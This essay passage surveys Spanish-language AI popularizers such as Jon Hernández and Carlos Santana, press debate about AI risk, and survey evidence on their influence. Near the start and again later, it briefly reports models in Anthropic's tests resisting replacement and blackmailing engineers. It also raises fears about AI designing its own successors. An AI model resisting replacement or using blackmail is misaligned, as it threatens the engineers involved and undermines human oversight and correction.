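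Bengio's claim about behaviour therefore holds for experiments. His further claim, that AIs have goals nobody gave them, is harder to establish, because a model that resists replacement may only be trying too hard to finish its task. Which explanation is right makes little difference to an engineer being blackmailed, but it matters a great deal for the future. Better instructions might stop a model from pursuing its task too hard, but they wouldn't remove a wish to survive.

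### The book and the call to slow down

Spanish speakers could also read about these ideas in the press. On 4 April 2023, less than a week after Yudkowsky's essay came out, *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (Terrasa, 2023) covered the six-month pause letter in the newspaper El Mundo. It opened with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that creating a superior intelligence could be the greatest event in human history and also the last. The headline quoted the opposing view, that stopping development "no es la solución".

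Three years later, on 24 April 2026, the Planeta imprint Destino published a book-length version of Yudkowsky's case, *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* ("If anyone creates it, we will all die"; Yudkowsky and Soares, 2026). Another Planeta imprint brought out Hernández's book about a month later. According to the press sheet for *Si alguien la crea*, the smallest deviation is enough for a superintelligence to develop goals that conflict with ours, but there is still time to slow down and design protective policies.

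The publisher's choice of endorsements is unusual. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, writes that the book is wrong to predict human extinction but right about the challenge of advanced AI with its own goals. The journalist Marta Peirano calls it very interesting "even if you don't agree with its conclusion". A position like Sevilla's suits Hernández, because he can take the problem seriously without telling his audience that the world will end.

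The subject reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown and the heads of other leading companies backed him. Portillo's page for Onda Cero covers the controversy alongside Donald Trump's reply that the only control AI needs is a "strong and intelligent" president like him. Two weeks later, Vázquez Paredes (2026), in *Especialistas en IA exigen a los gobiernos leyes estrictas*, reported on specialists who wanted laws to prevent an "explosión de inteligencia", in which AI helps build better AI, which then builds the next version even faster. In April, Bengio had asked companies not to let AI they can't trust design its successors.

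Many Spanish-language commentators were unimpressed. *Frenar el ritmo de la inteligencia artificial*, a column published in El Español on 18 September 2026, complained of sensational headlines and arguments so weak that they caused "vergüenza ajena" (second-hand embarrassment). *IAs fuera de control, ¿peligro o marketing?*, an episode of the Spanish podcast Esto es lo que AI, asked whether machines were really disobeying or companies had found a brilliant publicity strategy based on fear. The suspicion is reasonable, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. But a company can profit from a warning that is true, and a model's attempts to blackmail engineers in tests make awkward publicity.

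In Argentina's La Nación, Parera (2026) interviewed the investor and academic Rebeca Hwang about the dangers of autonomous agents and why regulation won't be enough, in *Qué dice puertas adentro la comunidad de Silicon Valley sobre los riesgos*. The columnist Roger Senserrich put more faith in regulation. In *El robot del fin del mundo* (2026), he imagines a company making a city an offer that hardly any voter would accept: almost free energy from a new reactor, with a 10% chance over the next decade that it will explode and vaporise everything within 50 kilometres.

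His figure has some basis. At Davos, Bengio cited a poll in which 40% of machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes at 10%. But the poll surveyed opinion, and engineers can't measure that chance as they would measure a valve's failure rate. Senserrich's city also has an easier choice than any real government, because the company can't build its reactor anywhere else. If Spain banned dangerous AI, a company could train it in another country and Spaniards would still face most of the risk.

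### Misuse and the race

Cristian Canton, a former head of AI at Meta who now leads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre, rejects the extinction warnings. *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta* (del Castillo, 2026) quotes him in its headline as saying "No nos va a matar a todos" (it isn't going to kill us all). He thinks talk of everyone dying was premature and that "the real risk is in the misuse" of AI by people with bad intentions.

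Canton is closer to Bengio than the headline suggests, since Bengio also now worries more about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping by accident. They differ over how much effort the less likely danger deserves. Bengio thinks even a small chance of losing control justifies a large research effort, and his confidence that it can be avoided depends on someone building the safer kind of AI. The blackmail in Anthropic's tests doesn't count as misuse, because the threat came from the model and not from a person with bad intentions. But researchers staged those scenes, so they don't refute Canton's view of where the real risk lies today.

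In *La inteligencia artificial*, an essay for the magazine Letras Libres, López Blanco (2026) makes a similar argument to Canton's. He places the risk in the judgement of the people who design, launch and manage AI rather than in any supposed will of the machines, and concludes that regulation should apply to people and not to algorithms. Bengio would agree that talk of consciousness is unhelpful, but he thinks an AI can pursue a goal without being conscious. The conclusion about regulation doesn't settle much either, because even Yudkowsky's ban would apply to the people who run companies and data centres.

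Julio Gonzalo, the UNED professor whom Onda Cero invited to explain the company heads' appeal, pointed to the competition between them: "Hay una carrera por conseguir la superinteligencia artificial" (there is a race to achieve artificial superintelligence). That helps to explain why executives might ask for a slowdown while their own companies continue. A firm that stops alone falls behind its rivals, so even a sincere executive would want a rule that applies to everyone, though a cynical one who was already in the lead might want the same rule.

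## Other Spanish-language popularizers and the evidence of influence

More than twenty Spanish-language podcasts cover AI, as do YouTube channels, books and talks. Several of Hernández's fellow popularizers came to the subject by quite different routes.

Carlos Santana runs Dot CSV, a YouTube channel about how AI works. Gustavo Entrala, who used to run an advertising agency, makes videos about technology and has interviewed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In Argentina, the entrepreneur Santiago Bilinkis and the neuroscientist Mariano Sigman wrote *Artificial* (2023), a book about AI and what it means for people. *La bisagra de la historia* ("The hinge of history") is a podcast of interviews with Spanish-speaking experts on some of the century's biggest problems, including existential risk (the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse).

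| | Background | Main format | Main subject | On AGI and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Hernández | Photography | YouTube, podcast, talks | Using AI and preparing for it | Warns about losing control; gives Spanish office workers two years to become fluent |
| Carlos Santana | Computer engineering, business, data science | YouTube | How AI works and how to program it | In 2022, described AI with general abilities as a goal researchers were pursuing |
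| Gustavo Entrala | Advertising | YouTube | Technology and society | Interviewed Hinton about both; his own view is less clear |
| Santiago Bilinkis | Economics, founding companies | Books, talks | Technology in everyday life | *Artificial* covers work as well as the dangers of AI |
| Mariano Sigman | Physics, neuroscience | Books, talks | The human mind | Co-wrote *Artificial* |
| *La bisagra de la historia* | Varies with the guest | Podcast | Global problems, including AI | No single position |

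Audience size is harder to compare. Hernández had 800,000 or more YouTube subscribers in October 2026, but there are no comparable dated counts for the others.

The podcast *La bisagra de la historia* is the most direct link to the English-language debate about existential risk. Its hosts, Laura González Salmerón and Pablo Stafforini, interviewed Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI about trends in AI models. Another episode dealt with evidence in public policy, so AI is only part of the programme. The podcast received funding from Amplify, so it does not need to sell courses as Hernández does, though a funder can have preferences too. The hosts planned an episode a month and fell behind, which is too slow for AI news but matters less for a conversation about long-term trends.

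### Whether to learn how AI works

Santana has the technical training that Hernández lacks. According to a 2022 interview in Jot Down Kids, he took a double degree in computer engineering and business administration, then a master's in data science in Helsinki. He decided to start his channel in the summer of 2017, six years before Hernández started his. Some of Santana's videos teach people to program AI.

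This is close to the opposite of Hernández's remark that learning why the technology works is a waste of time. Morales paraphrased that remark, so Hernández's own words may have been milder.

In the interview, Santana defends derivatives, a school maths topic that teenagers often think they will never need. A derivative measures how much one thing changes when you change another, for example how much your final mark would rise if you studied maths for an extra hour a day. Developers use derivatives to train AI. Suppose a language model gives the correct next word a 20% chance, and a tiny increase in one of its internal numbers would raise that to 20.1%. The training program raises that number slightly, adjusts billions of others in the same way, and repeats the process with more text.

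Hernández's best argument is that details go out of date quickly. Santana explained AI art to the magazine through generative adversarial networks, in which one network forges pictures, another tries to spot the forgeries, and each forces the other to improve. By the end of 2022 the popular image generators used a different method, called diffusion, and anyone who had spent a month studying adversarial networks had to start again. Products change even faster. Hernández told Morales about two leaps in well under a year, first models that could use tools and then the apps Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work.

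But derivatives have outlasted all these changes. Developers used them to train adversarial networks and diffusion models, and still use them to train the models behind today's agents. So Hernández is right about particular methods and products but wrong about the basics, which anyone can learn in an afternoon at the level of the example above. The basics are also useful in an office, because someone who knows that a language model learned by predicting text will be less surprised when it invents a plausible court ruling, and more likely to check the rulings it cites.

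Despite his technical knowledge, Santana was not a reliable forecaster. He admitted that he hadn't expected AI to master language so soon. But in 2022 he said that people would be able to control any program by talking to it, such as by telling a video editor to shorten a clip by ten seconds. Agents now do something close to this, and their arrival surprised Hernández most. Santana also had an AI write one of his answers and didn't tell his readers until several questions later, which probably taught them more about language models than a definition would have.

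### Entrala's interview with Hinton

Hinton shared the Turing Award with Bengio and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Entrala interviewed him around the end of 2025. According to Guarnizo's essay for Sur, Hinton said in the interview that AI could overtake people in many kinds of intellectual work, and that nobody could then guarantee full control over it. His advice to viewers was "aprenda a pensar" (learn to think). Guarnizo takes this as a criticism of schools that train pupils in the routine procedures AI is now taking over.

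Hernández advises people to learn to use AI, Santana recommends learning some mathematics, and Entrala's guest, Hinton, recommends learning to think. Hinton's advice is the hardest to disagree with, but also the hardest to act on. Learning to think would help someone who follows all three popularizers decide which to believe, but as career advice it has the same weakness as Hernández's, because employers will pay less for human thinking if AI does it better.

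When Entrala or Hernández interviews a famous scientist, most of the ideas belong to the guest. A viewer who starts to worry about AI after watching an interview with Hinton might have come across him elsewhere anyway. The interviewer chooses the guest, asks the questions and brings an audience that may not follow the debate in English.

### Which subjects people discuss

It is much easier to show that a popularizer reaches people than that he influences them. He could influence which subjects people discuss, how they frame them, what they believe, or what firms and governments do, and each kind of influence would need its own evidence.

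To show that Hernández affects which subjects people discuss, researchers would have to find topics he raised before the news media did and show that press coverage or online searches rose afterwards. The existing evidence consists of articles about his interviews, which wouldn't exist without him. But El Mundo was already covering the call for a pause in April 2023, the year he opened his channel. Creators mostly explain or comment on the news rather than break stories, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026).

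They do reach many people. For its 2026 Digital News Report, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of 48 markets. In Spain, 40% of respondents get news from creators, according to the University of Navarra's *executive summary* (2026) of the national results. This includes 23% who use creators specialising in news and 24% who use creators who usually post about other things. The Reuters Institute's *Colombia* (2026) reports that 35% of respondents there use news-focused creators every week, including 40% of those aged 18 to 24.

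In Mexico, 66% of people use social media for news every week, according to the Reuters Institute's *Mexico*, and 19% say news-focused creators meet most or all of their news needs, according to the institute's summary of the global results. In Argentina, 13% name Luzu TV, which streams talk shows on YouTube, as a news source, up from 8% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Argentina*. Online samples probably overstate all of these habits a little, especially in Colombia and Mexico, where about a fifth of people aren't online.

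AI popularizers seem to have only a small part of this audience. The Reuters Institute's *Spain* (2025) lists the people Spaniards named most often when asked which creators they followed for news. Most of those it describes are politicians, presenters, comedians and commentators, such as the YouTuber Jordi Wild, and none specialises in AI. The answers come from surveys in 2024 and 2025, before Hernández's book came out. People who watch him for ChatGPT tips may also not think of him as a news source.

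### How people talk about AI

If Hernández had influenced how people frame the debate about AI, it would show in the words they use. If Spanish managers who had never mentioned the printing press began to cite his 60% figure, he would be the likely source. Articles about him repeat his comparisons, but reporters normally quote the people they interview, so these articles don't show that he has influenced how others discuss AI.

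Guarnizo's essay is a documented case of an idea passing through Hernández to a new audience, but the idea, the tiger cub, was Bengio's.

*Retos de la divulgación de la inteligencia artificial en los cibermedios españoles* (de Lara, 2022) analysed twenty articles about AI from Spanish-language digital media and consulted ten press professionals. It found that the coverage was hard for a wide audience to understand, had little connection with people's daily lives and lacked depth. Hernández, who started a year later, uses plain language and constantly connects AI with daily life, while Santana is stronger on depth. The study's sample was small and didn't include YouTube or TikTok, so it helps to explain why there was demand for popularizers but can't show what effect they had.

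### What people believe

The US-based Pew Research Center (2025) asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In Spain, 39% were more concerned than excited, 19% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. In Argentina, 39% were also more concerned, but only 13% were more excited. In Mexico, 35% were more concerned and 13% more excited. The median share of adults who were more concerned than excited was 34% across the 25 countries.

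According to Pew's report on the survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), interviewers spoke to 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025. They interviewed people by phone in Spain and in person in Argentina and Mexico, which is one reason not to read much into a gap of a few points. The survey didn't include Colombia.

The question was about AI in daily life, so the answers don't show how many people fear for their jobs. Someone can be alarmed by fake videos and still feel safe at work. *Voces del cambio* found that people in Latin America saw little threat to jobs, which would fit that pattern.

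These figures can't show how Hernández has affected public opinion, partly because his audience is too small a share of the population. If all 800,000 of his subscribers were adults living in Spain, which they aren't, and he made one in ten of them newly worried, that would be 80,000 people out of roughly 40 million adults, or 0.2 percentage points. Pew interviewed an average of nearly 1,200 people per country, which gives a margin of error of almost three points either way, so the change would be too small for the survey to detect.

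If Spanish opinion had changed more in the year Hernández opened his channel, some people would have credited him, and they could easily have been wrong. In the United States, where hardly anyone had heard of him, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it was 52% again in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the news about it are a much likelier cause of that jump.

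Comparing his viewers with other people wouldn't show how much he worries them, because people who are already worried may seek him out. Suppose 60% of his viewers in Spain were more concerned than excited, against 39% of the population, but 58% of those viewers had felt that way before they first watched him. His videos could then hardly account for more than two points of the 21-point gap. The University of Navarra's summary describes a similar pattern for news in general, in which people who look for news that matches their views put more trust in influencers.

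The bias could also run the other way. Pew Research Center found that older people and those who go online less are especially likely to worry about AI. Both groups are probably less likely to watch a YouTube channel about it. His viewers could therefore be calmer than the average Spaniard even if he had frightened many of them.

His viewers also have other sources of information. Egan reports in *Are news creators really the new barbarians at the gate?* that 60% of people who use news-focused creators also get online news from outside social media and video networks, compared with 51% of all respondents. Someone who watches Hernández has probably also read about AI in a newspaper, tried ChatGPT and seen a film about robots taking over. In Spain, 43% of people had discussed the news face to face in the previous week, so some of his ideas will reach people who have never watched him. A comparison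 of viewers with non-viewers would miss this indirect influence.

People who watch Hernández don't necessarily believe him, either. In the Spanish survey, 37% considered creators less reliable than news media and 35% considered them less knowledgeable. He may be more persuasive when a newspaper or news site quotes him. In Argentina, 26% of people trust the news in general, but more than half trust Infobae, which published both of his long interviews in Argentina.

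An experiment could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could recruit a few thousand Spaniards, randomly assign them to watch Hernández, Santana or cookery videos for a month, and survey their views on AI beforehand, just afterwards and three months later. Random assignment would spread people already worried about AI evenly across the groups.

Clips on Instagram and TikTok might allow a rougher test without an experiment. Around 60% of people in Spain who see news on those apps come across it by chance, whereas 54% of people who see news on YouTube go there to look for it. People who stumble on a clip are less likely to have chosen it because they were worried, although the apps' algorithms may have shown it to them for that reason. No published study seems to have measured Hernández's effect on opinion in any of these ways.

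### What firms and governments do

Influence on organisations could leave written evidence. A company's minutes might record that managers bought AI tools after one of his talks, or a ministry might cite him in a policy document. A stronger test would compare firms he has advised with similar firms still waiting for an appointment.

The public evidence of Hernández's influence is limited to his advisory work and his invitations to speak, including one to the summit in Mendoza. Firms that pay for a talk on AI have often already decided to act on it. He could still affect what they do next, such as which tools they buy or whether they train their staff before cutting jobs, but only the firms could confirm that.

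There is no public sign that Hernández has changed any government's policy, but a proposed Spanish law may well affect him. According to the Reuters Institute's *Spain*, the government has promoted a right-of-reply law that would cover influencers with more than 100,000 followers, or more than 200,000 across several networks. Hernández would easily qualify if YouTube subscribers count as followers, and a company could then demand a correction if he made a false claim about it. The threshold measures reach, presumably because officials can't count how many people an influencer has persuaded.
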